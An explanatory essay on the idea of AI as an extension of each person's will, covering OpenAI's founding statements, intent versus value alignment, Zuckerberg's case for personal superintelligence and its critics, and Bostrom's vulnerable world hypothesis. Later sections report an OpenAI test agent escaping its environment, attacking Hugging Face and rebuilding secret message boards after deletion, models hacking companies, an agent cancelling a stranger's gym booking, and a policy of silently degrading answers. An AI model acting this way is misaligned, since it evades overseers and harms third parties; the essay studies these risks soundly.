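# AI as an extension of each person's will, and whether a society of AI-empowered people stays stable

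## What does it mean for AI to be an extension of a person's will?

The extension-of-will view holds that artificial intelligence should carry out the aims of the individual who uses it, and that everyone should have it. Its best-known statement is in the announcement that launched OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, on 11 December 2015 (OpenAI, 2015). OpenAI was then a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other donors. Two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in the announcement that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and, "in the spirit of ...", spread "as broadly and evenly" as possible.

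The idea of AI as an extension of each person's will combines two claims, and a person can accept either without the other. The first is that an AI serves an individual, rather than a state, a company or some conception of the common good. The second is that everyone has an AI. A dictator with the world's only obedient AI would satisfy only the first claim. A government that gave every citizen the same AI, set to promote officially approved aims, would satisfy only the second.

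OpenAI's founders joined the claims because they thought the combination was safe. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their correspondence, which became public through a lawsuit between Musk and Altman. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that they build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he equated with the distributed future "that seems the safest". In the same email he proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people decide how to use it for the good of the world where that wasn't obvious. Three days before the launch, Musk drafted a version of the announcement in which AI would spread "as an extension of all individual human wills" so that its power would not be "overly concentrated". In his redraft an hour later, Altman opposed concentration "in the hands of the few".

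Neither draft has the word "evenly". Even distribution means that people have roughly equal amounts of AI, which is a stricter condition than everyone having some. The founders' safety argument depends on even distribution. When a fact-checker asked about this argument in March 2016, Brockman answered that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, but added that he would not claim to have all the answers.

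Musk and Altman had made the same case to the journalist Steven Levy in the month of the launch. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the interview at length in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay attacking the plan. Musk told Levy that some people favoured many AIs and others a small number, and that "probably many is good". He also said it was good to tie AI to individual human will. Levy asked what would happen if "Dr. Evil" used OpenAI's work. Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that he expected many AIs to stop "the occasional bad actors" in the same way. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. This balance-of-power argument holds that widely spread AI is safe because empowered people and institutions check one another.

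Elektor Magazine quoted another passage, in which Musk described each person as "essentially symbiotic with AI". He said that people already regard their email and phone apps as part of themselves, and that AI could develop in the same way rather than as a "large central intelligence". The magazine concluded that this kind of AI would be as good and as bad for humanity as people now are for each other.

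### One word in the founding sentence

Copies of the 2015 sentence end differently. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release on the day of the launch, and in that version the founders wanted AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The next day, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* quoted the same ending from OpenAI's website. OpenAI's page is still dated 11 December 2015, but the sentence there now ends "as possible". Nobody has established when OpenAI changed it. Alexander quoted the shorter ending six days after the launch, so OpenAI may have made the change within days.

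The founders' use of "safely" means that AI should spread as far as safety allows and no further. Without that word, feasibility would be the only limit.

This "safely" is easy to confuse with another that made news in 2026. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the mission statements in OpenAI's US tax filings. OpenAI promised AI "that safely benefits humanity" in its filings for 2022 and 2023, then dropped any mention of safety in the one for 2024. None of these filings contains the phrase about individual wills. Through 2023, OpenAI also promised to spread AI's *benefits* widely and evenly, but it dropped that clause in the 2024 filing.

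Promising to spread the benefits of AI is a much weaker promise than promising to spread AI itself. Someone who receives a cheaper medicine or a yearly dividend from an AI company gains from the technology but has no AI to direct. OpenAI's leaders leaned towards the weaker promise early. In a January 2016 email to his co-founders, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should enjoy the fruits of AI once it existed, and that keeping the science private was "totally OK". OpenAI's 2018 *Charter* likewise has "Broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle.

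### From an amplifier to a personal AGI

Altman returned to the stronger idea in 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI systems generally smarter than humans, to be "an amplifier of humanity". He also proposed that society agree on "extremely wide bounds" for the use of AI, and that individual users have a great deal of discretion within those bounds.

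In an earlier draft, Altman wrote "an amplifier of human will". He sent it for comment to Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI that surpasses human abilities. Soares objected that a wonderful future is fragile, and that increasing everyone's power at once is not the way to bring it about, much as spoiling a child is a poor way to raise one. He would gladly have endorsed an amplifier of the best parts of humanity. Altman changed "human will" to "humanity" in the published version, though it is not known whether he did so because of Soares's comment.

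Soares's second complaint was about access. He fully supported sharing the benefits of AGI, but equal access to the first such systems sounded to him like a nuclear bomb in every household, because he expected early AGI to be capable of overpowering the rest of the world. He thought equal access would be essential once that danger had passed. Someone who expects AI to gain power gradually can reject this complaint. The complaint about amplifying will applies however quickly AI gains power, because an AI that furthers each person's aims also furthers cruel and foolish ones.

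In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg gave the idea a more intimate form. He promised everyone an AI far beyond human ability that "knows us deeply" and helps each person pursue what they value. People would use it largely through devices such as glasses, which pick up what the wearer sees and hears. Zuckerberg contrasted this with a plan he attributed to others in the industry, in which a central superintelligence does all valuable work and humanity lives "on a dole of its output". He also wrote that Meta would be careful about what it released as open source, so people might be able to use a superintelligence without having their own copy. He argued for empowerment again in an August 2026 essay.

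OpenAI's leaders had by then restated their position twice. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) described two possible futures, one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and hold the power, and one in which people hold it "in a decentralized way". He chose the second, and made empowerment one of OpenAI's five principles. Under another principle, adaptability, he wrote that he could imagine periods when the company would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) named three goals for OpenAI, the last of which was to "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", to use in whatever way they choose. They called a broad distribution of power the safer future. They also asked for an international organisation through which the world could slow the most advanced AI development when necessary.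 OpenAI's version of the view therefore includes a way to slow development, and assumes that somebody will have the authority to use it.

### A tool, a delegate and an advocate

People who call AI an extension of the will may mean quite different kinds of AI, as a hypothetical dispute can illustrate. A tenant moves out of a flat, and the landlord keeps her $2,000 deposit, citing damage to the floor. She says the damage was there when she moved in.

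Suppose first that the tenant's AI is a tool that does what she tells it, one request at a time. She asks what the law says about deposits and gets an explanation. She asks for a letter and gets a draft, which she edits and sends, or decides not to send. Altman and Pachocki mean this sort of use when they write of AI that helps someone "understand a legal or financial decision". Nothing reaches the landlord unless she sends it, and her own time and patience limit how far she can take the dispute.

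A personal agent (an AI system that acts over time on behalf of one person) is a delegate when it acts without supervision, within limits set by its principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for). The tenant tells it to recover as much of the deposit as possible without going to court, gives it access to her email and photographs, and goes back to work. The landlord may well have a delegate too. In an October 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman imagined offices working this way, with people "trusting your AI agent and my AI agent to work most stuff out" and turning to humans only when necessary. He said OpenAI was "very far" from having this internally, but put that down to not having tried.

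When someone delegates a task to an AI agent, it makes decisions they don't see. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) lists the most important ones: which options the agent considers, which it excludes, which provider it picks by default and how it resolves conflicts between the user's constraints. Suppose the landlord offers $1,400 immediately. Arguing for two more months might bring in the full sum, but the tenant might lose the reference she needs for her next flat. Her instruction doesn't cover this choice, so the agent will make it for her. If it accepts the offer, she may learn only that $1,400 has arrived.

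An AI advocate needs to understand its principal's interests, including those she forgot to mention, and represent them to other people. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) compare such an advocate with other intermediaries by asking whether an intermediary represents one side, as a lawyer should, or goes back and forth between both, as a matchmaker does. They also ask whose interests it advances and how far it shapes the relationship itself. In their analysis, today's digital platforms are go-betweens that serve their own interests. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar want agents that act exclusively for the user and could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

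The tenant's advocate would infer from her messages that the reference matters more to her than the last $600, and would advise her to settle. It might also find that the landlord had overcharged her for heating the year before, and raise a claim she had not thought of. But if a rental website ran the agent, and the landlord was a better customer of the website than she was, she would have what Kapoor and colleagues call a platform agent. It would use its intimate knowledge of her for someone else's benefit.

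Even a loyal advocate can go too far. *What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, a question on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, gives the example of an employer who wants an employee to do certain tasks at work. The employer also wants their parents to be well looked after, but does not want the employee to do this. Pursuing all of a person's goals is therefore different from doing what the person wants done. The word "will" fits the tool best, since a tool extends only what its user has decided. An advocate extends its user's interests, and will sometimes argue with the user's decisions. Zuckerberg's glasses are closer to the advocate, while Altman and Pachocki promise AI that does not "replace human judgment about what matters", which is closer to the tool.

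### Doing what the user wants and doing what is good

Researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI's aims match the right ones, but they disagree about which aims are right. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, proposed a deliberately narrow definition, now called intent alignment, under which an AI is aligned with a human operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns the AI's motives rather than its competence. An AI that buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges, has made a mistake but is still aligned. Knowing H better would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. An aligned AI would also try to judge when a decision is important enough to interrupt H with a question. Christiano conceded that the definition is imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and even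 less clear what "what H wants" means.

Value alignment, by contrast, means that an AI acts on good values of its own, even against its principal's wishes. Suppose the tenant asks her agent to alter the date on a photograph of the floor. An agent with only intent alignment would alter it convincingly, while a value-aligned agent would refuse. But the value-aligned agent might also conclude that the landlord, who is behind on his mortgage, needs the $2,000 more than she does, and stop pressing her claim. It would then be judging the dispute, however wisely, when she wanted it to represent her. The extension-of-will view relies on intent alignment because an AI that acts on its own idea of the good brings another will into the dispute.

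Developers lean the same way. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* describes instruction-following as the "de-facto current primary alignment target". *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues instead that perfecting intent alignment alone might raise the risk of catastrophe, and that AI should follow values a society has chosen democratically. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* contrasts two AIs from film. HAL 9000 kills its crew by following the logic of its mission, whereas Skynet turns on humanity to preserve itself. An AI that only ever extended its user's will would not rebel as Skynet does, but it could still cause harm through obedience, as HAL does.

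In practice, companies mix the two. In his April 2026 principles, Altman offered users as much autonomy as OpenAI can reasonably give them, alongside a duty to minimise harm. This is intent alignment within bounds set by someone other than the user. A rule that stops the tenant from forging a photograph seems harmless, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that the techniques used to enforce it also let a company impose any other rule on its users, legitimate or not.

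### One power or many, and what keeps the peace

A world is unipolar if one actor can overrule all the others, and multipolar if many actors have comparable power. In the Levy interview, Altman feared a unipolar world and proposed a multipolar one as the remedy. Musk also saw the rivalry between laboratories in these terms, and in a February 2016 email in *OpenAI Email Archives* he accused DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A world with a billion personal agents is still unipolar if they run on one company's servers and the company can alter or switch off all of them.

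Altman's answer about Dr. Evil relied on good people outnumbering bad ones, but numbers help only when defence is feasible. That depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to do a harm compared with how hard it is to prevent it. Altman gave two examples in 2026. AI may make it easier to create a new pathogen, and he called for society-wide countermeasures that work against any pathogen. AI is also getting better at breaking into computers, but defenders can use the same models to find and fix weak points first, so spreading AI helps both attackers and defenders in software. A virus is a harder case, because people cannot stop an infection by outnumbering whoever released it.

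The last term is social order, a condition in which people can expect to be safe, can count on others to keep agreements, and can settle disputes without force. The tenant's case depends on it. If she and the landlord have equally skilful advocates, the two agents can exchange letters about the floor for years at almost no cost. The quarrel ends because a court can rule on it and both sides expect the loser to comply, neither of which the agents provide. Altman and Pachocki recognise the point in a footnote on cars, which they write became broadly beneficial because societies built seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences, crash tests and roads around them. They mean the comparison as a case for wide use, but it equally supports restriction, since the state can refuse someone a licence.

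A society of AI-empowered people can hold together only if four conditions are met. Its most destructive members must not be able to do more damage than the rest can prevent or survive. Groups that could use AI to fight must still do better by settling, and must be able to trust the settlement. The tenant must keep enough money and influence for her claims to count against a landlord who may own far more computing power than she does, and the agent that writes her letters must still be working for her.

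## Why would many empowered people be safer than a few?

Many people who want AI spread widely fear what a government could do once it no longer needed its citizens. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, describes this fear in his blog post *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), which gives his own views and not the company's. He writes that political power has always rested on labour. Rulers needed soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the state, and taxpayers to pay for it. Any of these people could refuse, so rulers had to bargain with them. Automation may end that need. Machines could replace soldiers and police, software could replace most officials, and a government could draw its revenue from data centres instead of wages. People might still vote, but they would have little to bargain with.

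*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans could lose influence bit by bit, describes the same dependence in more detail. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Armies and police forces also restrain the governments they serve, because individual soldiers can refuse an order and a government that badly harms the population its soldiers come from risks a coup. An automated force would have no families in the population and no reason to refuse. It might also predict a protest and stop it before it grew.

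The paper's example is the rentier state, a country whose government lives largely on income such as oil revenue. Such a government taxes its citizens little, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the revenue to buy the loyalty of the elite and the military. The example is good evidence that a government's dependence on its citizens matters, but weaker evidence that losing it ends democracy. Norway has vast oil revenues and has remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found the oil. But Norway still depends on its citizens to staff its police and ministries.

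Ball's fear does not by itself show that everyone should have a powerful AI. Taxpayers and soldiers have power because they can withhold something the state needs. A personal agent gives its owner a different kind of power, the ability to find things out, organise, argue and resist. Having one would not make a government that runs on automated labour need her any more than before. Giving everyone a powerful AI therefore answers the fear only if these abilities make up for the leverage people lose when the state no longer needs their taxes or military service. Ball doesn't rely on personal AI alone. In an interview with Berruezo (2026), *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, he said that human preferences will go on mattering only if political and economic power stay spread out. The means he mentioned included redistributing wealth, changing liability law and forbidding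 AIs to own property.

A few weeks before Ball, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski argued in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that companies can hold too much power as well. His example was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had adopted a policy that could silently worsen some answers when a user seemed to be training a rival AI, then reversed it after researchers criticised it. Konwinski thought the real problem was that Anthropic had assumed the decision was its own to make.

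Konwinski accepts that AI could help people build biological weapons, but he thinks safety comes from error correction, as in medicine and aviation, where many people could look for mistakes and challenge assumptions. He wants a research commons that gives independent scientists enough computing power to work on the most advanced AI, though he explicitly rejects unconditional openness. His argument supports giving thousands of researchers the means to inspect and build such systems, but giving everybody a superintelligence would need a further argument.

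### Zuckerberg's argument, step by step

Mark Zuckerberg has made the fullest version of that further argument. He first set it out in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, which the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) covered in late July. He then published a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August 2026. He said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people talk about.

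Zuckerberg writes against the idea that researchers, given enough time, could perfect a single benevolent superintelligence. He doesn't present his case as a list, but it comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. People's values conflict, and no single AI can serve all of them at once.
2. Whoever controls the only superintelligence will therefore favour some people's values at the expense of others'. This is true whether the controller is a person, a company, a government or the AI itself.
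3. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, as long as none of them is far more powerful than the rest.
4. Giving everyone superintelligence keeps power balanced in this way.
5. The police, the military and other defenders will have more computing power than criminals, so they can contain people who misuse AI.
6. Therefore, a world in which everyone has superintelligence is safer than a world in which only a few have it.

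The premises about conflicting values make a good case against an AI monopoly. Zuckerberg mentions a leading AI model that refused to help draft a school's letter to prospective parents, on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Today the school can use another company's model. If there were only one AI, that model's values would determine whether the school could get AI help with the letter.

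In *AI #181*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that every way of running the world favours some values over others, including a world of personal AIs. He also thinks a superintelligence would be clever enough to balance many cultures. His objection is stronger for shared decisions than for private ones. Two neighbours can each follow their own AI's advice on how to educate their children, even if the advice differs. But if they disagree about whether their town should build a road past their houses, their AIs can only help them argue, and the town's decision will go against one of them.

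Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, who studies media at the University of Oslo, has a main objection that concerns shared decisions. His *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (2026) points to climate change, pandemics and war, which require people to judge and act together. Giving each person an agent that works for their own goals may not make a society any better at this, and people may come to rely less on one another. Like Zuckerberg, he rejects a single superintelligence, but he doesn't think removing a central controller is enough to create a democracy.

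Zuckerberg writes that competing interests "naturally" check and balance each other, citing democratic government as the model. But people built democratic checks deliberately, with elections, courts and written limits on office, and competing interests can also weaken them. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls the influence of states, markets and culture on one another "agnostic to human values", meaning it can help or harm people. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its wealth to sway governments and public opinion.

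Meta is a more recent example. Roy Austin, its former vice president of civil rights, shares Zuckerberg's distrust of absolute power. But in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, Austin (2026) asks how a balance of power is compatible with Meta's spending tens of millions of dollars against candidates who favour AI regulation. *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a Platformer column by the journalist Casey Newton, puts the company's planned spending for 2026 at $65 million. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a Meta rival.) Zuckerberg could be right about the value of balance even if his own company upsets it. But a rich company that helps choose its regulators weakens a check on its own power, and his account of natural balance doesn't explain what would stop it from doing so.

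### Equal access and unequal power

Balance requires people to have comparable amounts of AI, but Zuckerberg promises less than that. Meta would give everyone a free version and sell more computing power through an auction. He says the auction would guarantee the lowest possible price and direct computing power to whatever people collectively find most valuable. Brandtzaeg replies that auctions allocate resources by purchasing power rather than need. If the tenant and her landlord both bid for extra computing power in the week of their hearing, the landlord can probably outbid her. Austin adds that a third of the world's people have no internet access.

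The company that distributes the AI may gain more power than anyone who receives it. The researchers Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt make this point in the Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone*. In 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised Facebook access in developing countries as a way to support people's social and economic rights. Trajano and Luyt argue that Facebook itself benefited most, by expanding into new markets. A personal superintelligence could likewise make each user more capable while also making Meta more powerful.

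Zuckerberg's partial answer is that he wants several competing laboratories, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and a private mode that even Meta cannot see into. These would limit what any one company could do to its users, but they would not make the users equal to one another, so premise 4 fails in its strict form. He may need only a looser form, in which nobody has so much more AI than everyone else that the rest cannot resist.

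The premise about defenders openly relies on inequality. Zuckerberg writes that society's defenders must always be stronger and better equipped than the people who threaten it. He says defenders will get more intelligence from the same models by running them on more computers, and will sometimes have better models too. He also proposes that AI companies give governments training checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is complete, so that officials can secure important systems early. Mowshowitz sees a conflict between equipping defenders better and giving everyone the same models.

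A government can be strong enough to deal with any gang yet too weak to defeat the whole population, as Zuckerberg's argument requires. Suppose a country has 100 million people with one unit of computing power each, and its government has 10 million units. The government has 10,000 times as much computing power as a criminal gang of 1,000 people, but the citizens together have ten times as much as the government.

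The citizens' advantage is easier to lose than the government's, though. A government can direct all its computing power at one target, whereas citizens first have to agree to act. If only one citizen in twenty joins in, they have 5 million units, half as many as the government. They also need to control the machines. If all 100 million agents run in data centres that the government can order a company to switch off, the citizens could lose all their computing power. And the government's 10,000-to-one advantage over the gang helps only against harms that more computing power can prevent, which may not include the release of an engineered virus.

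### A lawyer, a security expert and a business

Zuckerberg supports his argument with three thought experiments. In each, he first imagines that only one person or business has a certain kind of superintelligence, then that everyone has it.

He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would deliver justice more fairly and efficiently than they do now. This is plausible to an extent. The tenant in the deposit dispute probably can't afford a human lawyer to recover $2,000, and the landlord may already have one.

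But the lawyers make the result fairer only because a court can enforce its rulings, which the agents cannot do. Without such a court, the landlord could read the tenant's flawless proof and still keep the money. The example therefore shows that equal AI can improve a working court, but it assumes the social order that a balance of power is meant to explain.

The court would also have to change. If expertly argued claims cost nothing to bring, people would bring many more, and human judges could not keep up without AI of their own. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that AI that drafts and interprets the law could make it too complex for people to follow unaided. Whoever controlled the judges' AI would then have power over every case, even if the lawyers were evenly matched.

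Zuckerberg's second example is computer security. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the same AI, they would use it to find and fix the weaknesses in their own systems. This example depends much less on an existing authority, because when a hospital fixes a flaw in its software, the repair itself stops the attack, whether or not there are any police. If AI eventually made most software provably secure, as Zuckerberg expects, defenders would not need more computing power than attackers.

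Somebody still has to make the repairs, and until then attackers have an advantage. Mowshowitz describes an Australian man who asked his AI agent to get him into a popular gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system let anyone cancel other people's reservations, so it cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the waiting list and moved the man up. When he asked it to undo this, it couldn't. Nobody involved was a criminal, and the weakness had probably never mattered before, because few customers would have bothered to look for it. Once every customer has an agent, such weaknesses matter immediately, and the owner may be the last to learn of them.

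Zuckerberg tacitly accepts that distribution won't be enough at first, since he asks AI companies to help governments protect critical infrastructure and to work with law enforcement to identify attackers. As evidence for openness, he notes that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open models to repair its systems after a security incident. Mowshowitz replies that the company had refused on principle to join OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes that give trusted partners access to closed models. The case shows that open models were useful to a defender who wanted independence, but not that the defender had no alternative.

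The third example is business. Zuckerberg argues that a single company with superintelligence would outcompete all the others, whereas superintelligence for everyone would make the economy more dynamic and its prosperity more widely shared. Like the lawyer, the entrepreneur needs a state that enforces the law. Competition makes people richer when companies have to win customers with better or cheaper products, but not when they can steal a rival's designs, ignore contracts or secretly agree on prices. Superintelligence would make a company better at all three, so property, contract and competition law would have to keep up. Equal intelligence would also make other inequalities matter more. If two bakers get equally good advice, the one with more savings and the better location will probably do better, and can put the profits into another shop.

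All three examples compare a single owner with universal ownership and leave out everything in between. Ella Markianos notes in Platformer that OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed the release of models skilled at hacking and given selected defenders access first. Ownership by several companies under public supervision would be another intermediate arrangement. We can't tell from an argument against monopoly whether these arrangements are better or worse than immediate access for all.

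Something dangerous in one person's hands can also be dangerous in everyone's. Newton illustrates this with the television series *House of the Dragon*, where one family rules by brutal force because it alone has dragons. When the family splits and both sides keep their dragons, a ruinous civil war follows, and nobody suggests making people safer by giving everyone a dragon. A second lawyer can answer the first, and a security expert can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, but a second dragon can't restore a town that the first has burned. It can threaten revenge, which might deter an attack, but deterrence is much less dependable than fixing a flaw.

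### Power against power

Ball offers a more cautious version of the argument, which leaves room for courts and police. He takes it from James Madison, a principal author of the US Constitution, who warned against relying on "parchment barriers", limits on power that exist only in writing. In Ball's account, Madison and his colleagues assumed that people and institutions would seek power, so they set those ambitions against each other rather than spreading power as widely as possible. Ball compares their design to a solar system, in which moons circle planets and planets circle a sun, held in place by opposing forces. For AI, he wants no single actor or small group to be able to dominate the rest.

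Under this standard, the balance is wrong if individuals lack broad access to AI and control over the tools through which they exercise their freedom, or if any malicious person can easily do great harm to thousands or millions of others. Zuckerberg acknowledges the danger from malicious people but treats restriction as a step towards centralisation. Ball sees preventing such harm as part of the balance itself, and accepts that a few risks call for narrowly limited collective action. He also mentions dangers that don't start with malicious people, and writes that claiming decentralisation solves everything would be a pretence.

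Ball's own fear creates a difficulty for this model. Written limits on power lasted because somebody could defend them. In Federalist No. 46, Madison estimated that the largest standing army the United States could support, 25,000 or 30,000 men, would face a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens. He assumed that a country's population limits the size of its army. If a government can manufacture its soldiers, that limit disappears and the militia no longer offers much reassurance. A modern balance would need a replacement for the militia, which might be citizens owning a large share of the computing power that the economy runs on, or several institutions each being able to block the use of automated force. Ball's post lists principles for working this out but does not yet propose a mechanism.

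Ball does accept that governments may need more power over AI in one respect. He told Berruezo that he had signed an open letter asking governments to work out how they could slow AI development if they wanted to, but he warned that such an ability, if badly designed, could become a "hugely tyrannical power grab". Zuckerberg writes that a policy that delayed American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. Both fear concentrated power, but Ball is willing to create some of it, under limits, to deal with dangers that balance alone would not stop.

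### Who holds power, and who controls the AI

Newton's main objection is that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a question of how power is distributed, when it should be about whether people can control the systems they build. Newton had recent evidence for his concern, because an OpenAI agent that was supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that its agents had coordinated their escape on secret message boards, and set the boards up again after the company deleted them.

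To keep AI under control, Zuckerberg expects agents with different goals to check one another, and he wants several laboratories to build models with different values as a further check. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation asked, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, why a balance of power would help if the superintelligences "swarm together contrary to human preferences". This is a serious problem for the argument, because a balance among people requires each agent to take its own principal's side. If the tenant's agent and the landlord's agent cooperated against both people, two agents would protect them no better than one, and adding more agents that cooperated in the same way would not help.

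However, the incident does not clearly favour restriction. It began with an agent under internal testing at a laboratory, so limiting public access would not have prevented it. Zuckerberg says the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because no other system can then check those models. Newton himself writes that the concentration of AI power is "terrifying". His objection does not weaken the case against monopoly, but it does mean that we cannot assume handing out more AIs will make people safer.

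*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, includes a reply from Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI. Aguirre noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. He asked what made Meta think that it or anyone else could control something exponentially smarter. He wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development and to steer it towards tools that people can control.

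If Aguirre is right that nobody can control a superintelligence, then nobody should have one, and it makes little difference whether it runs in one government laboratory or on every phone. His reply counts against both Zuckerberg and anyone who would entrust superintelligence to a careful few. It is a weaker objection to spreading the controllable tools that Aguirre favours. Someone has to decide who gets those tools, and Zuckerberg's reasons for giving them to everyone still apply.

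Mowshowitz thinks the plan would fail even if every AI were perfectly obedient and nobody used one to commit a crime. Suppose two traders have equally capable agents, but one reviews every decision while the other lets the agent act alone. The second trader wins by being faster, so the first must either stop reviewing or lose the business. Mowshowitz concludes that people with equal superintelligences would hand control over to them almost at once. The reasoning is sound where speed decides the outcome and people can't agree to slow down. It applies less well to a court, which sets its own timetable, or to a family planning a holiday.

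Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, makes a narrower criticism. He told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg is right that open-source AI is important, and that people need it for protection when others can use AI to attack voting and benefits systems. But he said that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit. Lane wants as much competition as possible, and support for open-source AI beyond such corporate interests.

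Newton's other objection is that people cannot learn from some mistakes. For biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg recommends controlling physical materials, developing cures faster, and changing course if harmful cases begin to appear. Waiting for cases is reasonable when the first ones are small, as with the gym's booking system. But in Newton's examples, an engineered pandemic and a catastrophic cyberattack, the first case could be the disaster, and a balance of power among the survivors would come too late to prevent it.

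## Can a society survive if almost anyone can do great harm?

A more general version of Newton's fear, that the first case of misuse could be the disaster itself, predates today's AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it has no way to un-invent a technology.

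### Easy nukes

An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted his colleagues to stop publishing. To persuade them, he would have had to explain the danger, which would have spread the knowledge further. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the students it sent home would have tried to guess why. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers still destroy many cities, people live without electricity, and the authorities may execute anyone they catch with banned materials.

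Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Treaties helped keep that number low, but they could work only because the materials for a bomb happened to be hard to make. A society that gives everyone a powerful AI needs similar luck with every weapon the AI could help someone build, unless it has some other protection.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or global economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

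The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is. States can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime before it happens. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. A personal agent with perfect intent alignment would serve one of these people as faithfully as it serves the tenant.

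The more damage a weapon does in a single use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If it were one bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, although groups like al-Qaeda or the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo would become much more dangerous. If it were a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, he expects some group would probably destroy civilisation within a few years. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

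An attack is also harder to carry out if it takes several people. Someone who needs four accomplices has to find them without alerting anyone, and any of them may lose their nerve or go to the police. An AI agent that could do the accomplices' work would remove this protection, even if it gave the attacker only information already available in a library.

### A hundred attempts a year

A simple calculation gives an idea of how well defences would have to work. The numbers are only an illustration, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose a billion people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and one in ten million of them tries each year. That makes 100 attempts a year. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in a year is:

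1 − (1 − p)^100

To keep this below 1%, p has to be about 0.0001 or lower, so about 99.99% of attempts must fail.

| Share of attempts that fail | Chance of at least one success in a year | Chance of at least one success in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 99.999% | 0.1% | 1% |

In this example, even a police force that foiled 99 of every 100 plots would probably let one succeed within the year. Even a yearly risk of 1% compounds to 63% over a century.

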